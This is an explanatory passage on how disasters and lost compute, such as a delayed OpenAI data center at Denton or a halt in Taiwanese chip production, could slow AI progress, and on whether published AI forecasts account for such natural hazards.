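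The delay at Denton can also be compared with OpenAI's total compute. If that total was on course to quadruple in 2026, the site's capacity equaled about 7% of it in the middle of the year. If the site had opened on time, OpenAI's compute would have been almost three weeks further ahead. The computing lost to the delay equals about four days of OpenAI's total computing.

Large cloud companies are better able to absorb such losses. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, spread over many sites. After a disaster, they could decide which customers got less compute than they needed.

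One company's setback delays the whole field less when its competitors are close behind. If another company is a month behind, a given capability arrives at most about a month later, even if the leader loses a year. A halt in Taiwan's chip production could delay the field more because it would slow most of the leading companies at once.

A halt in Taiwanese chip production would affect some countries more than others. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Chinese factories could keep making those chips during a halt, so China would probably lose a smaller share of its new compute than the United States and could narrow the gap.

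If American companies lost computing, China wouldn't necessarily catch up quickly. In Gan's pause scenario, a country six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, because 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from knowledge spreading from the leader. That percentage comes from fitting the model to a scenario, not from measurements of China, but the scenario illustrates why a shock to American companies might slow their followers too.

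### Do forecasts allow for natural disasters?

Some forecasts of AI progress include disasters, but they rarely give natural hazards a separate probability. The best-known example is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Sanders and Allyn-Feuer. They estimated the probability that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable human work, at human cost or less, by 2043. They divided the question into ten steps and multiplied the probabilities, which gave 0.4%.

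Five of the steps concerned events that could derail development.

| Event | Chance of derailing AI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 30% |
| War, such as an invasion of Taiwan | 30% |
| Pandemic | 10% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 10% |
| Severe economic depression | 5% |

Together these give a 62% chance that at least one event derails development. None of the ten steps covers earthquakes, storms, droughts or solar storms. The closest is war, because an invasion could shut down the same fabs as an earthquake.

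The forecast is now mostly of historical interest, since OpenAI's compute alone grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The forecast also assumes each event either derails AI or has no effect. But a one-year halt in chip production would probably delay AI by about a year or less, so it would make AI miss the 2043 deadline only if AI would otherwise have reached the goal shortly before then.

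Other forecasts leave out disasters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, but told them to assume no major disruption to science. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports that the world is on pace for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times the mid-2026 number. That projection assumes the number keeps doubling every nine months. Whitfill and colleagues allow for slower growth in compute but not for a fall in the total, and Gan assumes that compute keeps growing even when research stops.

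Leaving natural disasters out of a forecast makes little difference to its central estimate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a year-long halt in Taiwan's chip production were 1% a year. Even if each halt delayed AI progress by a full year, the average delay would be less than four days per year of the forecast. Over a decade, however, the chance of at least one such halt would be almost 10%, so forecasts of slower scenarios should include this risk.
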